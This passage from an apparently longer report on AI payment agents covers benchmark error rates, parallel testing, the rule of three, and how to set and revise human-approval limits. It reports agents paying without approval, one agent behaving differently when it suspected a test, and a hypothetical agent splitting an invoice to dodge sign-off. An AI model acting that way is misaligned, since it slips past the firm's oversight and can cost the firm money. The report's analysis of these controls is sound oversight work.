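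Many of the faults would be familiar to an accounts department. In one task, the agents deducted fees from the amount they credited to a merchant, then charged the fees again, in 27 of 32 attempts. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 overpaid two suppliers by $21,320 in five of eight attempts because it paid everything they were still owed instead of the authorised instalments. Across nine tasks that required approval, agents went ahead with the payment in 255 attempts, 41 of them without a matching approval. Grok 4.7 accounted for none of the 41.

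Rupawalla concludes that agents should not yet handle financial workflows unsupervised. That is fair for the tasks tested, but the preprint has only one author, who works at a company that keeps the test environments private. GPT-6.1 Sol was also both the grader and one of the models tested, though a second model agreed with most of its grades.

The most encouraging figures come from Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, which tested 12 model configurations on 80 tasks that involved small purchases of data, often several in one task. Some of the simulated sellers were dishonest. Of 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of these included a payment or budget error:

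| Main cause of failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| Duplicate payment | 55 |
| Paid above the listed price | 55 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 |
| Unsupported evidence or delivery | 12 |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 |
| Incorrect expense report | 10 |
| Did not finish | 8 |

The best three models, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, each failed only one task and made no payment or budget errors. However, many of the purchases cost a cent or less, each model attempted each task once, and the researchers' company operates the gateway the models ran through.

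Larkmoor can't use any of these scores as its p. A benchmark task may have a dozen requirements, and an agent that misses one fails the task even if it sends the right payment. Benchek and colleagues chose tasks because three earlier models had scored poorly on them, while most of Larkmoor's invoices are routine. The benchmarks are more useful for deciding which errors to look for, with duplicates near the top of the list.

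### Running the agent alongside staff

Larkmoor can measure its agent's error rate by running the agent alongside its clerks for a month or more. The agent processes the same invoices but has no credentials to make payments.

1. Fix the model version, the instructions and the tools, and write down what counts as an error.
2. Give the agent its own copy of the ledger and update it as if its proposals had gone through. In the live ledger, the clerk's payment would mark the invoice as paid, so the agent would have little chance to pay it twice.
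3. Keep the clerks and the agent from seeing each other's answers.
4. Use a program to compare the payee, account, amount, date and ledger match. A third person then decides from the documents who was right about each difference.
5. Check a random sample of the payments on which the clerk and the agent agree, because the same forged invoice may deceive both.

The third person matters because clerks also make mistakes and some cases are open to interpretation. Even when three experts graded the same answers for Benchek and colleagues, their raw agreement was 92.8%.

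Larkmoor will want to correct the agent's instructions as errors turn up, but it should not count those corrected cases as successes. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deciding when an agent is fit to deploy, avoids this problem in a clinical setting by selecting a threshold on one set of cases, freezing it, and measuring performance on 375 others. Larkmoor could use the first two weeks for corrections and count only the payments after that, restarting the count if it changes the instructions again.

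A parallel run should also look as much like normal work as possible, because an agent that treats the invoices as a test may behave differently once the payments are real. During development of Bank-World, one agent called an email "likely planted", and another split a $204 credit in two because it assumed an evaluator wanted to see two deposits.

### The rule of three

If the parallel run produces 1,500 payments and no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. The rule of three estimates how high it could be.

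If each payment has the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that n payments are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,500 clean payments, the approximation 3/n gives 0.2% and the exact formula gives 0.1995%. The approximation is less accurate for small samples. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives an exact bound of 13.9% after 20 clean trials, while 3/n gives 15%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6, so 1,500 clean payments support an error rate below 0.31%.

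A small sample without errors is weak evidence that an agent's error rate is low. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) criticise the common practice of trusting an agent after ten approvals without a problem, because ten such results cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. The same limit applies to o3's ten identical answers in the first cash-management scenario. GPT-6 Astra made no payment errors in 80 tasks, which only supports an error rate below about 3.7% of tasks.

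A low bound can also allow a lot of errors. At 0.2%, Larkmoor's agent would still make about 20 wrong unattended payments a month.

If errors do turn up, the firm needs a larger sample to support the same claim. The approximate figures at 95% confidence are:

| Errors found | Upper bound after 1,500 payments | Payments needed for a bound of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 1,500 |
| 1 | 0.32% | 2,370 |
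| 2 | 0.42% | 3,150 |
| 3 | 0.52% | 3,880 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing automated control policies, shows the same pattern under a looser standard. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is at most 5%, at 90% confidence, takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. A firm that finds an error after 1,400 payments can either count the error or restart the test with the corrected agent. It cannot fix the agent and continue to 1,500 as if there had been no error.

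The bound also depends on how thoroughly someone checked for errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatment, advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were when no harmful events are reported. If Larkmoor's checker misses one wrong payment in five, 1,500 payments with no detected errors support an error rate below 0.25%, not 0.2%.

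### When a clean record misleads

The formula assumes that the 1,500 payments are independent, but they often aren't. Suppose they come from 30 suppliers that each sent 50 invoices in the same layout. If the agent reads a layout either correctly every time or wrongly every time, Larkmoor has only 30 independent results. Even if every payment was correct, the agent could still misread nearly 10% of layouts, and the next new supplier could produce 50 wrong payments.

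Agents can repeat the same mistake. In a Bank-World task to divide $40,000 among three partners, two models made a combined 15 mistakes, and all 15 produced the same wrong payments. The total was correct each time, so checking it would not have caught any of them.

A second model can make the same errors as the agent it reviews. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how agents follow banking conduct rules. Adding an AI reviewer raised the share of unauthorised transactions handled correctly from 68.8% to 87.5%. On a rule that required counting a 14-day withdrawal period, the rate stayed at 66.7%, plausibly because the reviewer and the agent made the same date error. Larkmoor should therefore count errors by supplier, layout and cause as well as by payment.

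Testing can also miss types of failure that have not happened yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes testing until the estimated upper bound on the chance of an unseen failure falls below a chosen threshold. In its simplest form, the method also assumes that cases are independent and come from the same distribution, so it does not solve the problem of 50 invoices in one layout.

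The error rate for large payments is harder to measure because they are rare. In a month of parallel running, Larkmoor's agent would process 10,000 payments, and finding no errors would support an overall error rate below 0.03%. But only 200 of those payments would be above $12,500, so the same result would only support a rate below 1.5% for that group. At 1.5%, three large payments a month would be wrong, totalling $360,000 on average. Larkmoor would need seven and a half months to collect 1,500 large payments. It can't assume that the agent is as accurate with them as with $500 invoices, since large purchases often involve instalments, retentions and contract terms that small ones don't.

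A model update may make an agent's error record obsolete. In Agent Money Benchmark, sellers asked Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 nine times each for a second payment on data they already had. Opus refused every time, while Sonnet paid every time. A firm that switched between them to save money would get very different purchasing behavior. Changing the software around the same models can also change how often they are wrong. In *The Harness Is the Model*, one version of that software raised correct handling of third-party access from 88% to 100% compared with the baseline, but lowered correct transfer screening from 100% to 90%.

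Larkmoor should keep the documents and settled answers from its parallel run and test every new version of the agent on them before using it for payments. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents, allows a result of "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail. In its example, 50 trials against a required success rate of 85% give a lower confidence limit of 78.9%, which is too low for a pass. A firm limited to pass or fail would probably choose pass at that point, because the update is ready and nothing has obviously gone wrong. Larkmoor should keep using the old version until the result is clear.

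The calculation fails against fraudsters, because p is stable only if future payments resemble past ones, and fraudsters choose the invoices that the agent is most likely to get wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 budget tasks in Agent Money Benchmark but only 26.9% of the tasks with adversarial sellers, so no number of clean runs on the budget tasks would have revealed its weakness against those sellers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported count can be interpreted only with its sampling rule, target behaviour and error criterion. Larkmoor should report its results on ordinary invoices separately from those of any test with planted fraud, and should not present either as evidence of protection against an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

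### Sampling payments after launch

Once the agent pays by itself, Larkmoor has no second answer to compare with the agent's, so it has to create one. Each month, a program should choose unattended payments at random. A person who did not supervise the agent should then work out from the original documents what Larkmoor ought to have paid, before seeing the agent's explanation.

Supplier complaints are not a reliable measure of how often the agent is wrong, because Larkmoor would hear about underpayments and late payments but much less about overpayments. Drug regulators face a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using those reports to estimate how common a side effect is, and recommends the rule of three for effects that did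 not appear in trials.

With a simple random sample, the reviewer would spend most of their time on the smallest payments. Of 300 payments drawn from the 9,800, only about 24 would fall between $2,000 and $12,500, although that band accounts for more than half of the money paid unattended. If all 24 were correct, the band's error rate could still be nearly 12%. If the reviewer instead checks 150 payments from each band every month and finds no errors, the upper bound on each band's error rate is about 2% after one month and about 0.4% after five, provided the agent and the invoices haven't changed. To estimate the overall rate, Larkmoor must weight the two results by the number of payments in each band, because larger payments are heavily overrepresented in the sample.

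The reviewer can also check payments that look suspicious, such as two similar amounts to one supplier in the same week. The reviewer will find more errors per hour this way, but Larkmoor should leave these checks out of the estimate of p. Otherwise the estimate would rise whenever the reviewer got better at choosing what to check.

### What the agent's own confidence adds

If the agent could identify the payments it was unsure about, Larkmoor could send them to a person whatever their size. Asking the agent for a confidence figure takes almost no effort.

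The evidence so far does not support relying on an agent's stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Overconfidence appeared late in the tasks, and averaging over all steps hid it. This is a problem for payments because the transfer comes near the end, after the reading and matching. Lin and colleagues also show that accurate confidence at each step does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task, since an early mistake affects later steps.

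Training can somewhat improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence figures that matched its eventual results. The agent got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at a given task would fail. The main tests used a small model in text-based games, so it is unclear how far this carries over to finance. If it does, Larkmoor might be able to use confidence to identify that credit notes in a foreign language need a person, but confidence would be less useful for finding the one bad payment among 50 similar invoices.

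An agent may also identify missing information and proceed without it. In one Bank-World attempt, Grok 4.7 noted that the customer had not said how much money to keep for payroll, then moved the entire $10,105.91 into the customer's operating account and offered to change it later.

Larkmoor can test the idea with little extra work during the parallel run by recording the agent's confidence figure with every proposal. If the agent is wrong on 2% of the payments where its confidence is below 90% and on 0.1% of the rest, the figure is useful for choosing extra payments to review. If the two error rates are about the same, Larkmoor should ignore the figure.

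## Setting and revising the value limit

Once Larkmoor has an error rate, it can work out the smallest payment worth a person's time to review. Sign-off costs about the same for a $900 payment as for a $90,000 one, but the loss it can prevent grows with the amount. The value limit should be the amount at which the cost of sign-off equals the loss it is expected to prevent.

### The break-even amount

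The calculation has four inputs. The error rate, p, is 0.2%, the upper bound that 1,500 clean payments support. The unrecovered share, L, is the fraction of a wrong payment that Larkmoor does not get back, and it averages 0.4. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, and it is set at 0.6. The review cost, c, is $6 per sign-off, including staff time and delay.

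Take a payment, A, of $10,000:

1. If the agent pays alone, the expected loss is A × p × L, or $10,000 × 0.002 × 0.4 = $8.
2. A reviewer catches 60% of wrong payments, so sign-off prevents A × p × L × d, or $4.80.
3. Sign-off costs $6, which is $1.20 more than it saves, so the agent should make this payment alone.

Sign-off pays for itself when A × p × L × d is greater than c. The break-even amount, A*, is therefore:

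A* = c / (p × L × d) = $6 / (0.002 × 0.4 × 0.6) = $12,500

This figure takes no account of whether a payment crosses a border, which can change most of the inputs. Applied to all of Larkmoor's payments for a month, it compares with other limits as follows:

| Value limit | Sign-offs | Review cost | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (agent pays everything) | 0 | $0 | $26,640 | $26,640 |
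| $12,500 | 200 | $1,200 | $15,120 | $16,320 |
| $2,000 | 1,000 | $6,000 | $12,816 | $18,816 |
| $0 (a person approves everything) | 10,000 | $60,000 | $10,656 | $70,656 |

With a limit of $12,500, Larkmoor spends $1,200 on review and prevents $11,520 of expected loss. Lowering the limit to $2,000 would add $4,800 in review costs and prevent only another $2,304 of expected loss.

Of the $15,120 that remains, $7,440 comes from unattended payments and $7,680 from approved ones. A firm that wants to reduce its losses further should therefore consider a second approver for its largest payments before it lowers the limit. If a second approver, who also costs $6 per payment, catches half of the errors the first one missed, that prevents another $19.20 of expected loss on a $120,000 payment. By the same break-even calculation, a second approver is worth paying for on payments above $37,500.

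Manufacturers face a similar choice with parts from suppliers. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a tipping point that W. Edwards Deming, a quality-control statistician, proposed in 1986. The tipping point depends on the cost of inspecting a part, and the right policy is to inspect every part on one side of it and none on the other. The value limit applies this rule to payments of each size, so the formula never leads to reviewing, say, a third of all $8,000 payments. Larkmoor still needs its random sample of unattended payments in order to measure p.

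The all-or-nothing result assumes that one error does not cause another. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) drops that assumption and lets the expected harm of each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that nobody reviews. For an agent whose harm per action is about a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of its actions instead of none. Some errors at Larkmoor do cause others, since a false match can leave an invoice open for the agent to pay again. But the added harm depends on a propagation factor that few firms could measure, so correcting the ledger quickly is more practical than adding this factor to the formula.

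### Older rules for referring a case to a person

Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of asking someone is a much older idea than language models. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based version, published in 1970, for classifiers (programs that assign cases to categories). Chow's rule lets a classifier leave a case undecided when the probability of error is too high. In the form given by *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), if leaving a case undecided costs a fifth as much as an error, the classifier should decide only when its chosen category has more than an 80% probability of being correct.

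*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) defines the threshold as the cost of declining to decide divided by the cost of an error, both measured relative to a correct decision. For a $50,000 payment at Larkmoor, an error costs $20,000 on average and referral costs $6, so the agent should refer the payment if the chance of an error is above 0.03%. This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only 60% of them, the threshold rises to 0.05%. Solving for the amount instead of the probability gives the formula for A*.

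*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives almost the same rule for banks. A bank should investigate a transfer when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of investigating divided by the amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent, so the expected loss is €100 and a €10 investigation is worthwhile even though the transfer is probably legitimate. The rule assumes that the bank loses the whole amount of an undetected fraud and that an investigation always prevents the loss. Under those assumptions, Larkmoor's limit would be $3,000.

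Their rule uses a separate error probability for each transfer, while Larkmoor's limit uses one error rate for all transfers. If Larkmoor had reliable individual probabilities, it could hold a payment above $2,500 if the chance of error was 1%, and release one of up to $50,000 if the chance was 0.05%. This would direct reviewers' time much better than a single limit does. But Höppner and colleagues stress that the probabilities must be calibrated, meaning that 1% of the payments rated at 1% are wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and an agent's stated confidence is not yet accurate enough to rely on.

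A firm could also let the agent decide when to seek approval by telling it what errors and reviews cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this approach with eight language models in *Act or Escalate?* In one task, a model predicted whether a lender had approved a loan, saw how accurate such predictions usually were, and chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half when it was 91%. In a separate comparison without the stated accuracy, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the conditions tested.

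Instructions helped to some extent. The share of cases GPT-5-mini handled correctly rose from 64.7% to 87.1% when it was told that an error cost four times as much as asking and was allowed to reason more. A small open model trained to calculate the expected cost chose correctly in nearly all cases, but only when it had an accuracy figure. Without one, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84%.

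These were small or older models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. Payments also require far more caution than the tests did. An error on the $5,750 payment for filter housings costs $2,300 on average, which is 383 times the cost of a review, while the highest ratio in the training was 50. The agent should therefore make that payment without a review only if it is at least 99.7% sure the payment is correct. Larkmoor should calculate the limit itself and have a fixed program apply it. The agent can still ask for help with a payment below the limit, but it should not be able to release one above it.

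Learning to defer extends Chow's rule by also estimating how likely the person is to be wrong. The system then sends each case to either the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to get it right. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds unequal costs of error and a maximum workload for each reviewer. Without a maximum workload, such a system may send every case to the best reviewer, which no finance department could sustain. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

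Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, dropped the assumption that a reviewer is equally accurate all day. One of their simulated reviewers starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100%, then declines towards 70% as cases accumulate. Their system accounts for these changes and was more accurate than earlier systems for the same amount of human work. Both groups simulated the reviewers, so neither result gives a value of d for a real finance team. Larkmoor can still apply the main point without the software, which is that the detection rate depends on how many payments it sends for review.

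### How the limit changes with its inputs

The limit is inversely proportional to p, L and d, so halving any one of them doubles the limit. Doubling the review cost also doubles it.

| Change from the worked example | Limit |
|---|---|
| None | $12,500 |
| The agent is wrong ten times as often (p = 2%) | $1,250 |
| The agent is wrong a quarter as often (p = 0.05%) | $50,000 |
| No money comes back (L = 1) | $5,000 |
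| Almost all of it comes back (L = 0.05) | $100,000 |
| Reviewers catch half as many errors (d = 0.3) | $25,000 |
| Each sign-off costs $15 | $31,250 |

If p, L and d could each be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, the true break-even amount could be anywhere from $3,700 to $42,200. The $12,500 limit is a sensible starting point, but it is too imprecise for Larkmoor to spend much time debating whether it should be $12,000.

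Multiplying the averages of p, L and d can also give a misleading limit when L and d vary between types of error. Suppose a quarter of the agent's errors are payments to the wrong payee, where L is 0.9 and reviewers catch 30%. The rest are mostly duplicates, where L is 0.23 and reviewers catch 70%. L and d still average 0.4 and 0.6, but the limit rises to about $15,800 because reviewers now mostly catch errors that would have cost little. A firm with enough data should calculate p × L × d for each type of error and add up the results.

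If reviewers catch only 30% of errors instead of 60%, the formula gives a higher limit, so Larkmoor would send them fewer payments. Each sign-off now prevents half as much loss, so a payment must be twice as large to justify the $6 review cost. But raising the limit would barely help. Suppose 60 of Larkmoor's 200 large payments are between $12,500 and $25,000, with an average of $18,000. Releasing them without review would save $360 a month in review costs and add about $260 in expected losses, for a net gain of $100. Restoring the detection rate to 60% would prevent $5,760 a month in losses on the original 200 payments, so Larkmoor could spend up to $28.80 more on each sign-off and still break even.

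The limit alone is also a poor measure of review quality. A quick check that costs $6 and catches 30% of errors gives the same $25,000 limit as a careful one that costs $12 and catches 60%. On the same 200 payments, the quick check would save Larkmoor $4,560 a month after review costs, and the careful one would save $9,120.

Lowering the limit can increase losses if the extra workload makes reviewers less effective. At a limit of $2,000, reviewers would have to check 1,000 payments each month instead of 200. If their detection rate fell from 60% to 40%, they would prevent $9,216 of expected loss instead of the current $11,520, at five times the cost. At any detection rate below 50%, Larkmoor would lose more than it does now because the extra reviews would distract staff from the largest payments.

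Firms also tend to underestimate the cost of delay. If a supplier charges 5% annual interest on late payments and sign-off makes a payment one day late, the delay costs about 0.014% of the amount. Since this cost grows with the payment, including it raises the limit from $12,500 to about $17,500. If sign-off makes payments more than three and a half days late, the interest exceeds the loss that review prevents, so review isn't worthwhile at any amount. Larkmoor can avoid most of this interest by having the agent submit large payments for approval a week before they are due.

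### A ceiling on the largest single loss

The expected loss is the same for a certain loss of $100 and a one in 10,000 chance of losing $1 million. A firm could absorb a $100 loss every month, but losing $1 million could leave it unable to pay wages. The formula also puts no upper bound on A*, which approaches infinity as the detection rate approaches zero. A firm that followed the formula would let its agent pay any amount if its reviewers caught nothing.

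Larkmoor therefore needs a ceiling, set at the largest single loss it will accept from a payment that nobody approved. It should assume it will recover nothing, because an average recovery of 60% does not guarantee that it will get back any of a particular payment sent to a criminal. A reasonable ceiling is the amount the firm could lose in a day without missing payroll, breaching a loan condition or having to explain itself to its owners. Larkmoor's directors settle on $25,000.

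The value limit is the lower of the break-even amount and the ceiling. It is currently the break-even amount, $12,500. If the error rate fell to 0.05%, the break-even amount would rise to $50,000, and the limit would be the $25,000 ceiling. The ceiling applies to each payment separately, so it would not stop the agent from making fifty wrong payments of $12,000. Preventing that requires a limit on the total paid.

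Larkmoor should handle legal risks with automatic checks and rules based on the type of payment, rather than the value limit, because some harm has little to do with the amount. Suppose one payment in 100,000 goes to a sanctioned company, and each one leads to a $300,000 penalty, whether the payment was $500 or $50,000. The expected penalty is $3 per payment. A reviewer who caught 60% of these cases would prevent $1.80 per payment at a cost of $6, so human review would cost more than it saves on this risk. Larkmoor must still comply with the law, and software can check every payment against a sanctions list for much less than $6.

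The formula also counts only Larkmoor's own losses. If the agent pays a three-person supplier $900 instead of $9,000, Larkmoor still owes the difference and loses almost nothing, so L is close to zero. But the supplier may be unable to pay its staff that month. Larkmoor could reasonably require sign-off for unusually low payments to small suppliers, even though the reviews would cost it more than they saved.

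### How organisations have set their limits

A firm with a new payment agent will often start by copying an existing staff limit, such as the £1,000 for an accountant in Lloyds Bank's example. This is easy to explain to auditors. But staff limits are based partly on an employee's seniority, the possibility of losing their job, and the slow pace at which a person makes payments. A staff limit suits the agent only if the agent's values for p, L and d produce a similar figure.

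Round numbers are also common, and courts have accepted them when a cost comparison supports them. *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corporation* (Breyer, 1988) concerned a bank that had stopped examining the signature on every cheque. The bank examined all cheques above $1,000, any it had reason to suspect, and a random 1% of those between $100 and $1,000. Most banks at the time used a threshold of $2,500 or more.

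An employee of Zapata stole blank cheques and forged many of them, almost all for between $150 and $800. The bank paid $109,247 before Zapata noticed the forgeries on its statements. Zapata argued that a bank takes no care over a cheque it does not examine. Breyer disagreed, because reasonable care often depends on how the cost of prevention compares with the risk of loss. The new system saved the bank about $125,000 a year, and a bank officer had estimated that annual forgery losses would stay at $10,000 to $15,000. Zapata offered no contrary evidence.

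The reasoning supports a threshold like Larkmoor's, although the case concerned a bank's duty over cheques and would not settle a dispute about an AI agent. The case also shows the weakness of using past losses to set a limit. One employee who kept her forgeries below $1,000 passed at least seven times as much as the bank expected to lose to forgery in a year. The bank's estimate may have been accurate for ordinary forgeries, but the threshold offered little protection against someone who stayed below it.

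The US government has come closest to using the break-even formula. Its agencies normally have to examine every payment voucher before paying it, but they can examine just a sample of the small ones. By 2003, GAO's manual limited sampling to vouchers of $2,500 or less, and each agency had to set its own limit within that maximum by comparing costs and benefits. An agency therefore used the lower of a calculated figure and a ceiling, as Larkmoor does.

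GAO's *Payment Processing* (2003) responded to a request from the Defense Finance and Accounting Service, which pays the US military's contractors, to raise the maximum to $500,000. The service handled about 78,000 vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion, and expected the change to save $4.2 million a year. It argued, reasonably, that its small review team would cover over 53% of the money instead of 6.5% by concentrating on the largest vouchers.

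GAO refused the agency's proposal for a $500,000 threshold. The agency had found errors in 13.4% of the vouchers it reviewed, but its selection method did not allow conclusions about the rest, and it had counted only the first error on each invoice. GAO also observed that the agency seemed to have based the threshold on the number of staff available, because at $500,000 the review team could examine 1,000 of the manually processed vouchers a month.

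A firm with too few reviewers may have to accept a higher limit for a while, but it should know what that costs. GAO requires a sampling plan to state a tolerable error rate, the rate at or below which sampling saves money. The equivalent for Larkmoor is c / (A × L × d). If Larkmoor allowed unattended payments of up to $500,000 and its other inputs stayed the same, the agent's error rate would have to be below 0.005%. Larkmoor would need 60,000 clean payments to support that claim, and a firm that makes 200 large payments a month would not make that many in 20 years.

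The 2003 decision also affected the officials who certified federal payments. They were personally liable for improper payments, but an authorised sampling plan protected them from liability for vouchers that nobody examined. No such law applies to Larkmoor's finance manager, but the question of who is responsible will still come up after the first large mistake. The firm should record in writing who approved the limit, so that it does not later blame a clerk for a payment the clerk never saw.

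GAO was more flexible in *GSA's Post-Payment Examination of Utility Invoices by Statistical Sampling* (1988), when the maximum was $1,000. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, wanted to pay utility bills on arrival, including bills well above the maximum, and check only some of them afterwards. GAO did not object in principle to the larger amounts, because the government could deduct any overpayment from a known supplier's next bill, so L, in Larkmoor's terms, was low. GAO also suggested that audit data could justify higher thresholds for particular types of invoice. But it rejected the plan as submitted because nobody would have checked the accuracy of bills below the agency's own estimates, so their error rate would have been unknown.

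Audit materiality, the size of misstatement that could influence someone who reads a company's accounts, would be a poor basis for Larkmoor's payment limit. For a firm that pays out $400 million a year, materiality could easily exceed $1 million, so the agent could make almost every payment without human approval. Materiality also applies to errors in the accounts rather than to lost money. If the agent sent $200,000 to a fraudster and Larkmoor recorded the loss correctly, the accounts would contain no misstatement.

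### Raising the limit

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers relax approval requirements on the basis of demonstrated performance instead of fixing an agent's autonomy in advance. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) describes a policy that turns the available evidence into a maximum level of authority. For payments, the rule of three makes this easy to calculate. If n checked payments contain no errors, p is at most about 3/n, so the limit they support is:

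A = c × n / (3 × L × d)

With Larkmoor's figures, each clean payment supports about $8.33 of limit.

| Checked payments | Errors found | Upper bound on p | Limit supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0 | 1.25% | $2,000 |
| 800 | 0 | 0.375% | $6,700 |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.2% | $12,500 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 0.32% | $7,800 |
| 1,500 | 2 | 0.42% | $6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | $25,000 |

The checked payments should come from the range that the new limit would exempt from human approval, since checking $500 invoices provides little evidence about larger ones. Larkmoor makes 800 payments a month between $2,000 and $12,500, so a parallel run without errors would support a limit of about $6,700 after one month and $12,500 after two.

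Using the upper bound is deliberately cautious. A firm that wanted only to minimize expected cost would use its best estimate of p, which is well below 0.2% after 1,500 clean payments, and would set a higher limit. The caution seems worth some extra reviews, because future invoices will differ from past ones in ways the calculation does not cover.

Raising the limit above $12,500 would be much harder. A limit of $25,000 requires 3,000 clean payments, which would take more than four years to collect if Larkmoor makes only 60 payments a month between the two amounts. The agent will probably have changed several times by then. Larkmoor could also count smaller payments if its tests showed that the agent was equally accurate with them, but it should treat equal accuracy as an assumption and keep checking it.

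Records of past sign-offs provide some evidence of the error rate, since a person has already examined every payment above the limit, but reviewers miss 40% of errors. As a result, 1,500 approvals with no errors found support an error rate of at most 0.33%, rather than the 0.2% they would support if reviewers caught every error. Larkmoor should have someone recheck a random sample of approved payments using the original documents.

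It may be easier to raise the limit for one type of payment, as GAO suggested for utility bills. If Larkmoor gets back 95% of any overpayment to its electricity supplier, L is 0.05 and a limit of $25,000 requires an error rate no higher than 0.8%. A record of 375 error-free payments would support that rate. The higher limit should apply only to bank accounts that Larkmoor has already verified, because it would recover far less if the agent paid a forged bill.

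Someone accountable for the losses, such as the finance director, should approve any increase in the limit, rather than the reviewers whose workload it would reduce. The agent should not be able to change the limit or the error records used to set it.

### Lowering the limit

Some events make the old evidence unreliable, and Larkmoor should decide in advance what happens after each one. Otherwise it will have to decide during an incident, when suppliers are waiting to be paid and someone is likely to argue that the problem was a one-off.

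| Event | New limit |
|---|---|
| The model, its instructions or its tools change | $2,000, until the new version passes a retest |
| Larkmoor replaces its accounting or supplier system | $2,000, until a new parallel run supports more |
| A reviewer finds a wrong unattended payment that nobody had noticed | Recalculated with the error included |
| The same error affects several payments to one supplier | $0 for that supplier, until Larkmoor fixes the cause |
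| The agent pays a fraudster | $0 for all payments, until Larkmoor knows how it happened |
| Reviewers catch fewer errors than before | Unchanged, even though the formula gives a higher figure |

A new model needs a retest even if it is better on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that neither a model's size nor its family predicted how readily it requested help, so an update could change how many small payments the agent refers to staff. A new supplier system can cause errors even if the agent hasn't changed, for instance by putting the net amount in the field that used to hold the total.

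Larkmoor can afford these temporary reductions. A week with a limit of $2,000 adds about 200 sign-offs and $1,200 in review costs, part of which Larkmoor recovers in prevented losses. It is harder to find people to do 200 more reviews without becoming careless. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agent down when the queue exceeds the cap. It also recommends planting known errors among the payments awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which would give Larkmoor a measured value for d.

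A single missed error should not always reset the limit to its starting value. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1%, half the rate Larkmoor assumes, would still make at least one error in 1,500 payments about 78% of the time. If Larkmoor cut the limit to $2,000 after every such error, the limit would stay there for much of the year without good reason. Recalculating the limit is fairer. One error in 1,500 payments reduces it to $7,800, and it can return to $12,500 once Larkmoor has checked 2,370 payments with no further errors.

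Larkmoor should still lower the limit faster than it raises it. Under the European fraud-rate table, a bank has two consecutive quarters before it loses its higher cap. That would be far too slow for an agent that can repeat a mistake within minutes. The program that enforces the limit should reduce it as soon as someone records one of these events, and only a named person should be able to restore it.

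## Limits on totals, new payees and speed

The $12,500 limit applies to each payment separately, so Larkmoor's agent could make forty payments of $12,000 and move $480,000 without anyone's approval. That is more than the roughly $443,000 it pays unattended on an ordinary working day.

### Fraud, workarounds and repeated errors

A fraudster who knows or guesses the limit will stay below it, as Zapata's employee did with her forged cheques. The money may go to one account or many. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes account takeovers in which 50 or more transfers go to different accounts at several banks at once. A cap on each payee would not stop fifty such payments of $12,000, which would total $600,000.

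An agent may also split a payment when no fraudster is involved. Suppose it has to settle a $30,000 invoice today, but the payment is still waiting for sign-off. The agent tries three payments of $10,000 instead, and they go through. The supplier has received the right amount, so the accounts reconcile, even though nobody approved the payment. Larkmoor can prevent most of these workarounds by applying the value limit to the total due on an invoice or purchase order rather than to each payment.

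The third possibility is an innocent error that repeats. The agent sends $12,000, receives no confirmation from the bank and tries again forty times. Giving each invoice a unique reference that the program accepts only once would stop these retries, but it would not prevent repeat payments by an agent that mistakes a supplier's reminders for new invoices.

A cap on the total can limit the loss whatever the cause, but Larkmoor's response should depend on the cause. If it suspects fraud, it should stop all payments and call the bank immediately. If the agent split an invoice, Larkmoor should look for other invoices it handled the same way. For a repeated error, Larkmoor should correct the software and ask the supplier for the money back.

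### Adding up payments in a rolling window

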